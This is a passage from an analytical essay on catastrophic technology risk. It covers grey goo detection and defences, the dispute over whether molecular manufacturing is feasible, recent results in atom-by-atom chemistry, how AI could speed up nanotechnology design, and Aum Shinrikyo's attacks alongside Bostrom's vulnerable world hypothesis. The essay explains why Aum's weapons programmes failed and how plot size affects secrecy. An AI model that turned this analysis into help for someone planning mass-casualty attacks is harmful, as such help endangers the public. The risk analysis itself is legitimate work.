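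Finney did not account for the time it takes for heat to raise the temperature. Freitas's figure for the heat capacity of living matter implies that the replicators would have to equal about 0.4% of the biomass before they had released enough heat to boil it. That would take about 18 minutes from the four-degree level instead of nine. Finney also overstated the effect when he wrote that the heat would kill all life. Freitas calculated that the heat from burning the whole biosphere, spread evenly through the oceans and land, would warm them by about a hundredth of a degree. Even with these corrections, defenders would have only minutes to save life on land.

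Bradbury replied that growth could not be uniform. Deserts, ice and the sea floor have too little food, so the machines would multiply fastest in fertile regions and create hot spots there, which defenders could find from space and destroy. He also proposed a worldwide network of air and water sampling instruments, which should detect the by-products of conversion well before four degrees of warming. Someone, evidently Finney, answered the same day that fertile regions alone could hold billions of hot spots, too many to destroy one by one.

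More sensitive sensors would add little warning time. If the machines double every 100 seconds, a sensor a thousand times as sensitive would raise the alarm only ten doublings, or 17 minutes, earlier. With a trillion starting points, the cluster at each would weigh about ten grams at the four-degree level and ten milligrams 17 minutes before. Another participant, Eugene Leitl (2000), argued that watching for hot spots would fail if the machines hid and dispersed before they began to multiply. He thought defenders would need sensors and the means to respond throughout the landscape.

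Peter McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, questioned the heat limit because replicators need not convert everything they destroy. They might turn a tenth of the local biomass into more machines and disable the rest. Destruction could then spread about ten times as fast for the same heat, which would shorten the four months above to about 12 days. McCluskey concluded that the limit should depend on the least energy needed to disable living matter, which nobody had worked out. Freitas had recognised that a malicious attacker might want to destroy biomass without converting it, but he did not recalculate the heat limit for that case.

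Finally, Bradbury doubted that anyone irrational enough to want the end of life on Earth would have the resources to develop such advanced machines. The rejoinder set this doubt aside because Freitas had analyzed the technical question of whether an unstoppable threat could exist. "Aum Shinrikyo and the question of who would want mass destruction" tests Bradbury's doubt against a real group.

Freitas's conclusion holds up well for a release at a single place, because the machines would spread no faster than the wind and satellites would have days or weeks to detect their heat. But he also claimed that every scenario he examined would allow early detection and an effective defence. For a widely dispersed attack by machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds, this is true only if the defences are already in place when the attack starts.

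### Monitoring, defensive machines and bans

Freitas wanted satellites to monitor the Earth's whole surface continuously in infrared, and people to sample soil, sea and air. He also called for long-term research on countermeasures, which would eventually include defensive machines. He preferred machines that could not copy themselves. Defenders could build them in advance and station them around the world. Like other factory-made weapons, they could be designed solely for fighting, and wrecking a complex machine takes less energy than building one.

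Freitas applied the idea to "gray dust", airborne replicators that would live on sunlight and carbon dioxide until they blocked out the sun. A million payloads of 88 kilograms each, roughly one per town, could carry enough defensive machines to drag an extremely fine net through the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. But by his figures, the dust would go from blocking 1% of sunlight to blocking nearly all of it in three and a half hours. Defenders who waited for the sky to dim would therefore act too late, though he thought sensitive dust monitors might warn them earlier. Once the sky was dark, the dust would stop growing exponentially for lack of sunlight, and the defenders could catch up.

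Freitas's most ambitious proposal was a patrol of every plant and animal cell on Earth. There are about 3 × 10²⁶ such cells, and inspecting each one for 100 seconds a year would take about 10²¹ microscopic machines. Together they would fill only 1,000 cubic metres and use about ten gigawatts. If a single replicator entered a cell while the patrol was running, and its descendants spread to other cells, doubling every 100 seconds, one of the machines would probably meet an infected cell within about half an hour. At that point the whole infestation would still weigh far less than a grain of dust.

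Finney objected that nobody could have such a patrol in time. Machines able to enter every cell and recognise an intruder would be among the most sophisticated products of nanotechnology, and he thought grey goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over" before anyone deployed them. Freitas had in effect matched very advanced defenders against attackers less efficient than green plants. Bradbury answered that defences would develop in step with the threat, beginning with heat and gas sensors that already existed. Yudkowsky was not convinced that defenders would keep up, because hostile machines would be designed to detect them and hide.

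Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, thought that a successful shield would be a danger too. He wrote in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, April 2000) that nothing could prevent the artificial immune system Drexler had proposed earlier from "attacking the biosphere itself". Freitas's study came out the same month. Joy responded to Freitas later that year, calling any such shield "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it (quoted in Freitas, *Molecular Manufacturing: Too Dangerous to Allow?*, 2006).

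If the defenders cannot copy themselves, they cannot multiply out of control, which partly answers Joy. Occasional mistakes would also do little harm, because an organism can lose a few cells. A systematic mistake, such as treating the cells of one crop as intruders, would be much worse. Freitas said that methods of telling friend from foe still needed research. His design also would not protect against the people who ran it, because a fleet that could enter every cell and destroy what it found there would give whoever controlled it a weapon at least as selective as anything the shield was meant to stop.

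Joy's alternative was relinquishment, a decision not to develop the most dangerous technologies. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that this would make the world less safe, because the ban would fail while responsible groups stopped working on defences. The book quotes the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who blamed a British act of 1875 against private experiments with explosives and rockets for German missiles later falling on London rather than British missiles on Germany. One law does little to explain an event some seventy years later. The general argument is stronger, but it assumes that defence can keep pace with attack, which Finney and Joy doubted.

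Freitas and his co-author Ralph Merkle preferred a narrow ban. In 2000, Freitas had proposed an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves, with an exception for computer simulations. Nanofactories would remain legal but regulated, much as the law treats household fireworks differently from military explosives. Freitas and Merkle accepted that a small criminal minority would ignore any ban, so they wanted monitoring and defences prepared in advance against deliberate releases.

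Such machines may also be physically impossible. In a later research proposal, *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship" of the Existential Ecophagic Risk*, Freitas reported hints that the reactions for building diamond structures, which appear extremely reliable at about 80 kelvin, might go wrong too often at room temperature. A nanofactory could refrigerate its workspace, but a microscopic replicator would have no room for spare production lines or for checking each step, so one misplaced atom could ruin its copy. If Freitas's suspicion is right, diamond-based grey goo could not reproduce outdoors, although living bacteria already do so without diamond. In January 2008 the Lifeboat Foundation set up a fund to pay for the proposed study, as a first step in its "NanoShield" defence programme.

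The nearest biological parallel is mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in the journal *Science* asked that nobody create them unless compelling evidence showed they would be safe. They feared that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria, and that natural predators might not keep them in check. An escape could then cause lethal infections in many species and be impossible to reverse. Mirror bacteria would probably multiply far more slowly than Freitas's machines, but they would not produce a wave of heat that people could detect. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. In 2025, a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons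 already forbids making such organisms for hostile purposes, but as of 2026 no treaty specifically bans creating them for research, so restraint depends mainly on scientists and their funders.

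## The dispute over whether molecular manufacturing can be built

Freitas's suspicion that diamond-based grey goo could not copy itself at room temperature is part of a larger dispute over whether molecular manufacturing is possible in any form. If it isn't, the nanotechnology part of the scenario cannot happen, because nobody will ever have a nanofactory to steal or misuse.

### The proposal in *Nanosystems*

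Drexler made his technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his MIT doctoral thesis. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he described the book as more conservative than *Engines of Creation*, with fewer materials and fewer uses. He proposed a nanofactory in which conveyors carry reactive molecules to tiny devices that bring them together at chosen points. This process, called mechanosynthesis, positions molecules mechanically instead of relying on their random collisions in a liquid. Larger devices then join the resulting parts, as in Phoenix's later design.

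According to GiveWell, Drexler claimed that each device would carry out more than a million operations a second, and that a factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. A production system could double itself in the same time. The speed comes from small size, because a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion about a million times as often. In the interview, Drexler gave the example of a conveyor that carries molecules one nanometre apart at ten centimetres a second, delivering 100 million every second. Even after he cut that figure a hundredfold to be cautious, the factory could make the parts for another metre-sized factory in about 1,000 seconds, given enough power and cooling.

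A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so if each operation placed one atom, the factory would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices to finish in 10,000 seconds. To make that many, Drexler needed machines that build more machines.

He derived his figures from established physics. He later called the method "exploratory engineering" and compared it to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who studied space rockets around 1900, decades before anyone could build one. The method can show that a machine would work if it existed, but not how to make the first one. In 1992 nobody could make the main parts of a nanofactory.

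Drexler's other argument was that living cells already do something similar. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads genetic instructions and joins amino acids in the order they specify. Programmable molecular machines can therefore exist even though heat constantly jostles their parts. But a bacterial ribosome adds only about 20 amino acids a second, and it works in water with a fixed set of building blocks. Drexler's devices would have to work about 50,000 times as fast, without a liquid, on much stiffer materials. Richard Jones, a physicist whom GiveWell interviewed, accepted that cells prove nanoscale machines are possible but thought artificial ones were unlikely to outperform organisms at tasks organisms already do.

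### Smalley's fingers and Drexler's factory

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a family of hollow carbon molecules. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in 2001, he wrote that Drexler's tiny robots would "never" arrive.

In the main passages, which Finney copied to a mailing list, Smalley argued that every atom near a reaction affects the others, so a robot inserting one atom would also have to control all its neighbours, with a separate arm for each. The arms, themselves made of atoms, would not all fit in the reaction space, which is about a nanometre wide. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem is that the atom bonds to the arm carrying it, so the robot often cannot release it in the right place.

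Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed with three further letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. His devices would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms already hold one another in place. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that many reactions involve only two reactants. One can sit on a surface while a single tip carries the other, as experimenters had already shown with a scanning tunnelling microscope.

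Smalley then turned to Drexler's comparison of his assemblers to enzymes and ribosomes. He agreed that an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but argued that enzymes need water, so a machine that used them could not make silicon crystals, steel or anything else that living things cannot make. If Drexler had in mind some other chemistry that was as selective as an enzyme but did not need water, Smalley asked what it was.

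Drexler answered that nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Controlling the positions of molecules would replace the liquid by keeping apart those that might react in unwanted ways, and groups of atoms built around the reaction site could imitate a solvent's other effects. He pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without living cells. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that did work reliably would make up "a very, very short list".

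For much of this exchange, Smalley was attacking a free-roaming robot that copies itself, while Drexler was defending a stationary factory. Drexler had mentioned enzymes as evidence that precise assembly needs no fingers, but Smalley thought he was proposing to use enzymes. When Smalley asked for specific reactions, Drexler's letter instead described conveyors and computers and cited *Nanosystems*. Smalley concluded that Drexler's failure to offer a working strategy was a tacit admission that the idea could not work. That does not follow, because a workable strategy might still exist.

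Smalley was also wrong to say that enzymes work only in water. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) points out that the protein complex that releases oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment. His point about the short list was much better, because only experiments could show how many reactions a machine can control.

Other scientists divided the question in a similar way. The physicist Philip Moriarty, quoted by GiveWell, thought Smalley had misunderstood the chemistry and that Drexler deserved credit for the central idea. But he objected to extrapolating from a few well-chosen materials to the claim that assemblers could make "virtually anything". Jones doubted that rigid machines could survive the strong surface forces and constant motion at that scale. He wrote that if they worked only in a cold vacuum, their economic importance would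 be virtually nil. That conclusion seems too strong, because chipmakers do much of their work in vacuum chambers and sell products that are used in air.

### Two reviews

In 2003 the United States Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into stable patterns, could be used for manufacturing. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, held a workshop in 2005 and published its findings in 2006. It concluded that self-assembly could make materials and simple devices, and then considered Drexler's more ambitious proposal.

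Its members did not identify a specific error in his calculations, but they concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that such factories could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". They explained that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it, and that some of the necessary tools did not yet exist. They recommended funding experiments to test the theory. They also estimated that if chipmakers kept halving the size of the smallest features on their chips every five years, atomic precision would reach industrial production in about 40 years, or around 2046.

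The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had been harsher in 2004. According to GiveWell, its report said most scientists believed a mechanical self-copying robot was impossible. The report's few pages on the subject dealt mostly with that robot and relied partly on Smalley's letters, so they are weak evidence about molecular factories.

Open Philanthropy, then part of GiveWell, reviewed the risk in 2015. Its staff interviewed five specialists, including Drexler, Phoenix, Jones and Moriarty. The specialists generally thought some form of molecular manufacturing was possible in principle, but the reviewers could not establish which of Drexler's claims each of them accepted. The review was brief and focused largely on Drexler's views, and it disclosed that its author had worked with him at Oxford.

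Open Philanthropy thought grey goo very unlikely within a century, and considered the use of nanotechnology weapons in a global war uncertain but plausible. Even so, it gave the subject a low priority, well below engineered pandemics and AI. It said it ranked risks lower if they were highly unlikely to cause massive disruption this century, or if it had found less useful preparatory work that others were not already doing. For molecular manufacturing, it knew of few good projects to fund. It was also unsure whether faster research would be good or bad, since it would bring both the benefits and the weapons sooner.

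Drexler did not expect nanofactories in the ten years to 2025, but thought a well-organised programme might build them in that time. Nobody started one on the necessary scale, so his claim was not tested. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* suggested 2015 to 2019 for the first assembler or nanofactory, by analogy with the 45 years between two kinds of larger self-copying machine, and that period has passed. Moriarty told GiveWell in 2014 that, on an optimistic view, building small three-dimensional objects atom by atom might be possible in about 30 years.

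### Chemistry by touch

Some of the chemistry that Smalley doubted now works. CBN Nano Technologies made the 18-atom carbon pattern on silicon. Its predecessor, Nanofactory Corporation, was set up to pursue diamond-based nanotechnology. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. CBN's researchers reverse the arrangement. They scatter tall "tool" molecules over one surface and bring a flat-topped silicon chip close to one of them. The tool carries two carbon atoms. They switch off the voltage and push the chip towards the tool, going 50 trillionths of a metre further each time. After each attempt they take a new image to check for changes. If the reaction goes as planned, the carbon stays on the chip when they pull it away.

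The carbon can stick to the tool, much as Smalley predicted. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that on bare silicon the tool released its carbon in 107 of 197 attempts. In many other cases it kept the carbon and pulled a silicon atom off the chip. The carbon's bond to the tool is almost exactly as strong as the one it forms with silicon, so either may break. As a result, the team could generally plan no more than about five steps in a row.

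Both possible remedies worked. Blue and colleagues gave the tool a firmer grip by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, and also shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the relatively mild temperature of 77 kelvin. To get the original tool to let go of its carbon, Cowie and colleagues covered the silicon with hydrogen and cleared only the two spots where the carbon should attach. The tool then released its carbon in the right form 93% of the time. Sticky fingers are therefore a practical problem that chemists can sometimes solve, not the fundamental barrier Smalley described.

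His list is still short. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview of the CBN papers, mentions removing hydrogen and silicon atoms, placing carbon fragments and joining carbon to carbon. These reactions need no liquid, so in these few cases they answer Smalley's doubt about chemistry with "only dry surfaces and a vacuum". Nobody has yet used them to make a gear or a motor. The 2026 results show that individual reactions are feasible, but not that a factory is, although the Somewhereville page, a profile of a senior CBN scientist, presents them as resolving a question of feasibility.

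Reliability is one remaining gap. A run of 163 successes is consistent with a failure rate as high as 1.8%. At that rate, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed only about one time in six. The assembler design has 204 million atoms. If each atom took one step and nobody corrected mistakes, a 50% chance of a perfect copy would require no more than about one failure in 300 million steps. Cells copy DNA about that accurately, but only because enzymes check and repair the work. CBN has made a small start on error correction by removing silicon atoms left in the wrong place.

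The gap in speed is larger. Even if the microscope placed a pair of carbon atoms every second, it would need about 800 million years to make a millionth of a gram. A procedure that stops for an image after each small advance is much slower than that. Each tool is also used up once it delivers its carbon, so the operators have to move to a fresh one made by ordinary chemistry. A nanofactory would have to reload its tools automatically and run trillions of them at once.

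Most researchers who build with single atoms have aims other than molecular manufacturing. Phark (2025) reviews the field as a source of experimental quantum devices, which can be valuable even if made one at a time.

### DNA, proteins and very small robots

Biological molecules avoid the speed problem because they assemble themselves in parallel. In DNA origami, researchers design short strands that fold a long strand into a chosen shape, typically about 100 nanometres across. Billions of copies form together in a test tube, usually within hours. In 2018, researchers at the Technical University of Munich made an arm 25 nanometres long that electric fields could swing within milliseconds. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an anonymous digest, describes rules from the University of Texas at Austin for folding DNA faster and with fewer failures, and software for designing structures about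 a micrometre wide.

DNA structures are too floppy for the chemistry Drexler proposes. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that a printer made of biological molecules might position its working head to within a nanometre, but heat would shake it too much for it to place small molecules accurately. He wanted to use such printers to make stiffer machines, which would make even stiffer ones, until the last generation could work without a liquid. According to GiveWell, Jones thought it completely unclear how anyone would make that transition, though he could not rule it out.

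AI has helped most with proteins. In 2025, researchers at the University of Washington used it to design new enzymes that split a common type of chemical bond through a multi-step reaction. Each enzyme is a few nanometres across, and bacteria can produce it in bulk. But a new enzyme normally does one job. A general-purpose factory would need many such parts to work in sequence under a program's control and would have to make products stiffer than protein.

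The smallest robots are much larger than any of these structures. In December 2025, teams at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan presented light-powered swimming robots. Each has its own computer, measures about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, and can move about one body length per second. The robots are made in batches with chipmaking methods and do not build anything themselves. Each takes up about three million cubic micrometres, whereas Drexler thought a nanofactory could fit a computer with a few megabytes of memory into a single cubic micrometre.

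### What AI could speed up

Drexler described two routes to a nanofactory. "Soft" machines made of DNA or protein are hard to design but fairly easy to make, while "hard" machines made of materials like diamond are easy to design but nobody can make them yet. AI that is good at design should therefore help the soft route first, and the new enzymes are consistent with this.

AI could also do much of the design work for the hard route before anyone can build the machines. Drexler warned about this kind of "design-ahead" in 1986. His list of useful early work includes modelling reactions, writing a design language for nanofactories, compiling a catalogue of parts and designing finished products, all of which can be done on computers.

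One argument that AI could greatly speed up progress is that few researchers have ever pursued molecular manufacturing directly, and AI could supply the equivalent of many more. In the CBN results, a small change to one molecule helped turn an unreliable tool into one that had not yet failed, which suggests that good design can achieve a lot. An AI system could search through thousands of such changes. It might also run the microscopes, as the Oak Ridge system for moving single molecules has begun to do.

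The argument for a smaller effect is that much of the work happens outside a computer. Chemists have to make each new tool molecule, and people have to build and cool the microscope. Calculations also can't fully replace experiments. Blue and colleagues could not confidently predict from bond strengths whether their first tool would release its carbon, and they learned how often it did by repeating the experiment.

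In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson agreed that physics permits advanced nanotechnology but argued that this is little help in predicting when it will arrive. He guessed that researchers had come 10% to 30% of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation* and had "one to three centuries still to go", though at a steady pace his percentages imply 63 to 243 more years. A reader replied that the estimate made sense for human minds but that advanced AI could bring a real acceleration.

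If AI made every part of the work ten times as fast, Hanson's range would shrink to between 6 and 24 years. But if half the time goes on physical experiments that AI cannot speed up, the work would still take between 32 and 122 years, even with instant design. Nobody knows what share of the time experiments would take, and that share would fall if AI learned to run many laboratories at once. Some writers think a superintelligent AI could skip most of these steps, a claim discussed in "Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that builds nanotechnology".

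AI may also reduce the warning before dangerous capabilities arrive. Open Philanthropy's specialists thought that people who followed the field closely would be very unlikely to miss them approaching, unless a government worked in secret. They expected gradual advances first, such as stiffer structures and machines with more moving parts. An AI system could finish much of the design work without publishing anything, so outsiders would have to watch for signs of physical work instead, including purchases of specialised microscopes and unusual chemicals.

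## Aum Shinrikyo and the question of who would want mass destruction

A deliberate catastrophe requires a person who wants one, even if someone has built a nanofactory or an AI system that could do comparable damage. In April 2000, Bill Joy argued that such people would soon need very few resources. A month later, Robert Bradbury, defending Freitas's calculations, doubted that such a person would have the resources needed.

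### Joy's proposal and the replies to it

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, compared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large facilities. Joy expected the new technologies to require neither rare materials nor large facilities, so that individuals and small groups could misuse them. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, the products could also copy themselves. Because companies were developing these technologies for profit, the knowledge would not stay inside government laboratories.

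Joy was thinking of people like Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought the world was lucky that Kaczynski had not been a molecular biologist.

Joy saw relinquishing the most dangerous technologies as the only realistic answer, though it would mean limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. The United States reasoned that such weapons take enormous effort to create but that terrorists could then copy them easily. Joy admitted that inspectors would find it hard to tell forbidden work from legitimate work in commercial fields. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale and a code of conduct under which scientists would report violations even if they suffered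 greatly for it.

The philosopher Max More replied within weeks. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he put the chance of a successful worldwide ban at practically zero, since governments had failed to stop the spread even of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none, because "disarming the responsible" would increase the danger. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, argued in Communications of the ACM that work on a forbidden field would continue in secret, and that terrorists and other irresponsible people would end up with all the expertise. Both men also warned that sick people would go without new treatments.

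The two sides were closer on narrow bans. Kurzweil supported "fine-grained relinquishment", such as the Foresight Guidelines' rule against machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, and More saw some room for voluntary limits of that kind. Both mainly objected to giving up whole fields. But Kurzweil's argument assumes that outlaws could continue research in a field without the rest of science. The best evidence on that comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that had money and trained scientists and wanted to bring about the end of the world.

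### What Aum Shinrikyo tried to do

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio founded by Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the nonproliferation scholar Philipp Bleek describes how Asahara's prophecy changed. In 1985 Asahara predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive, and finally that they should hasten it by attacking other people. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the sect spent millions of dollars on its candidates and won hardly any votes.

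By then Aum had already killed people. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body secretly burned. Members killed the dead man's best friend when he tried to leave, and later killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and baby son. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for those involved to quit.

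The sect had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and the Sentinel Colorado reports another 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere at its peak. It owned about two dozen properties and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Some projects were close to science fiction. Members visited an archive in Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines, and the sect bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. Other projects were more serious. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a doctor.

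From 1990 to 1993 the sect made repeated biological attacks on targets that included Japan's parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two American naval bases. As far as anyone knows, these attacks harmed nobody. One member fell into a tank of what was supposed to be a deadly poison, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of illness afterwards.

Aum's chemical attacks did kill people. In June 1994 members released a nerve gas in a residential area of Matsumoto, and on 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour. The Japanese government's Public Security Intelligence Agency report *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* counts eight dead and 140 injured in Matsumoto, and 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo. The World's *30 years since Japan's worst domestic terrorist attack* (2025) puts the Tokyo deaths at 14, two of them some time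 after the attack. Japan executed Asahara and 12 other senior members in 2018.

### Why it fell so far short

Richard Danzig, a former United States Navy Secretary, led the most detailed investigation, and his team interviewed former members, some of them on death row. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig thought that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" that people acquire only in a laboratory. The sect's virologist had trained in the wrong specialty and lacked this feel. Chemistry was easier, because someone with suitable training could work from written instructions.

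Aum's structure added to its problems. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, which helped to keep the attacks secret. But the same people ran the weapons projects, and they often exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. They were also afraid of the police. In 1990 officers arrested three leaders for land fraud, unaware that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum's leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their weapons facilities.

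Danzig's team found the police "remarkably lax". After one biological attack, neighbours complained of a foul smell and officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack, about two years later.

Bleek concludes that the biological programme had more than enough reasons to fail. Even if the sect had solved the problem that probably stopped it, it would have faced several others. He also warns that much of the trouble came from bungling, which a later group might avoid. Asahara instead decided that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

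This record suggests that "knowledge alone", in Joy's phrase, is not enough. Aum's scientists could read the published research but could not do what it described. However, Joy was writing about future machines, and the fully automated nanofactory that Phoenix and Treder imagined would need no skill from its user.

The record is also a problem for Kurzweil, because a group that could not repeat decades-old work is very unlikely to advance a new science in secret. A ban would be more likely to leave the expertise with governments that cheat, as the Soviet Union did under the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. Aum does support Joy on one point, because such a group cannot steal a new and worse agent if no laboratory creates one. Bleek thinks the greatest hurdle in bioterrorism is probably obtaining a dangerous agent, and Aum apparently tried to steal one from a laboratory.

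### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if mass destruction became easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. This is physically impossible, but nobody knew that in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

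Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present state, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing serious crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He also discusses dangers that don't depend on such people, including weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first, much like the automated arsenals that worried Gubrud.

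He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the population is now about 1.2 billion people. Aum's two gas attacks killed 22 people, so they would have had to be over 50 million times as deadly to kill that many.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8.2 billion. He bases the one-in-a-million figure on his own judgement rather than a survey.

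### People able, people willing and the chance of success

A simple product shows why the number of willing people need not change for the danger to grow:

expected successful attacks = people able to try × share of them willing × chance that an attempt succeeds

The table uses Bostrom's one in a million for the willing share. The other numbers are invented.

| Situation | People able | Share willing | Chance of success | Expected successes |
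|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only specialists can try | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.0001 |
| Many more people can try | 10 million | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.1 |
| Attempts also succeed more often | 10 million | 1 in a million | 20% | 2 |

The danger in the last row is 20,000 times as great as in the first, although people have become no more malicious. Cheaper equipment and easier instructions let more people try, and better tools also raise each attempt's chance of success. Improved defences lower that chance.

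Making people less malicious helps less than one might hope. The last row implies ten willing people with a 20% chance each, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 89%. With half as many willing people, it is still 67%. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be. One attacker might be able to kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, a range of about four powers of ten, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers matters only if the technology's destructiveness falls within a band 0.3 of a power of ten wide, which is about 8% of the range.

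The sum's crudest assumption is that ability and willingness are unrelated. People who spend years becoming specialists usually have careers and families to lose, so the willing share among them may be well below one in a million. A group can get round this, as Aum did when its scientists used their skills to pursue Asahara's aim. Most of them would probably never have attempted mass murder on their own. Bostrom himself thinks motives matter more while only a few people can use a new technology, because laboratories can screen the people they hire.

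For the longer run, Bostrom considers preventive policing, with surveillance close enough to catch anyone who begins to prepare an attack. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software checks the recordings. At $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he regards as well known. Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that anyone looking for new advantages of stronger government should look just as hard for new disadvantages. One such disadvantage is the police state that Drexler warned about. The police could have caught Aum, at least, with much less surveillance, because they already had the neighbours' complaints and the samples.

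### Who would press the button

*Who shapes global risk* describes a test that Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, proposed in 2018 to identify who belongs in the willing group. Under this test, anyone who would press a button that instantly killed every human being is an apocalyptic agent. Most terrorists would not press it, because they have limited political aims. For example, rebels who want to free their country from a dictator would gain nothing by killing the people they hope to free.

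The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) lists some people who might want to do so, including religious fanatics who believe the world must end to be saved, extreme environmentalists who want nature to recover without people, and negative utilitarians, who think morality consists of minimising suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that the surest way to minimise suffering would be to kill everyone painlessly. Smart meant this as an objection to the theory, and a person can find an argument for extinction hard to answer without wanting to act on it.

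Asahara might have failed the button test, since he promised that his followers would survive. Torres's later chapter, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, allows for such cases by separating four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Many dangerous people hold only one of them. The button test leaves out some people who would gladly kill billions, so counting only those who want extinction would understate the danger.

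Groups with such aims have also been fragile. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* gives the example of RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s that wanted to destroy humanity to protect the natural world. Two of its recruits went to the authorities, and the police broke it up in 1972 before it had harmed anyone. A leader who wants nearly everybody dead has to recruit people with friends and relatives, and any recruit may have second thoughts.

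Suppose each member of a plot has a 10% chance of giving it away, independently of the others. A plot with twelve members, about the size of Aum's inner circle, would then have only a 28% chance of staying secret. With three members the chance would be 73%, and with one it would be 90%. Aum kept its secret longer than this calculation would predict, partly because it murdered people who tried to leave and partly because the police were slow. The calculation also shows that part of the protection against large attacks comes from the number of people they require, and technology that let one person do the work of twelve would remove most of that part.

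### What expert AI help would have changed

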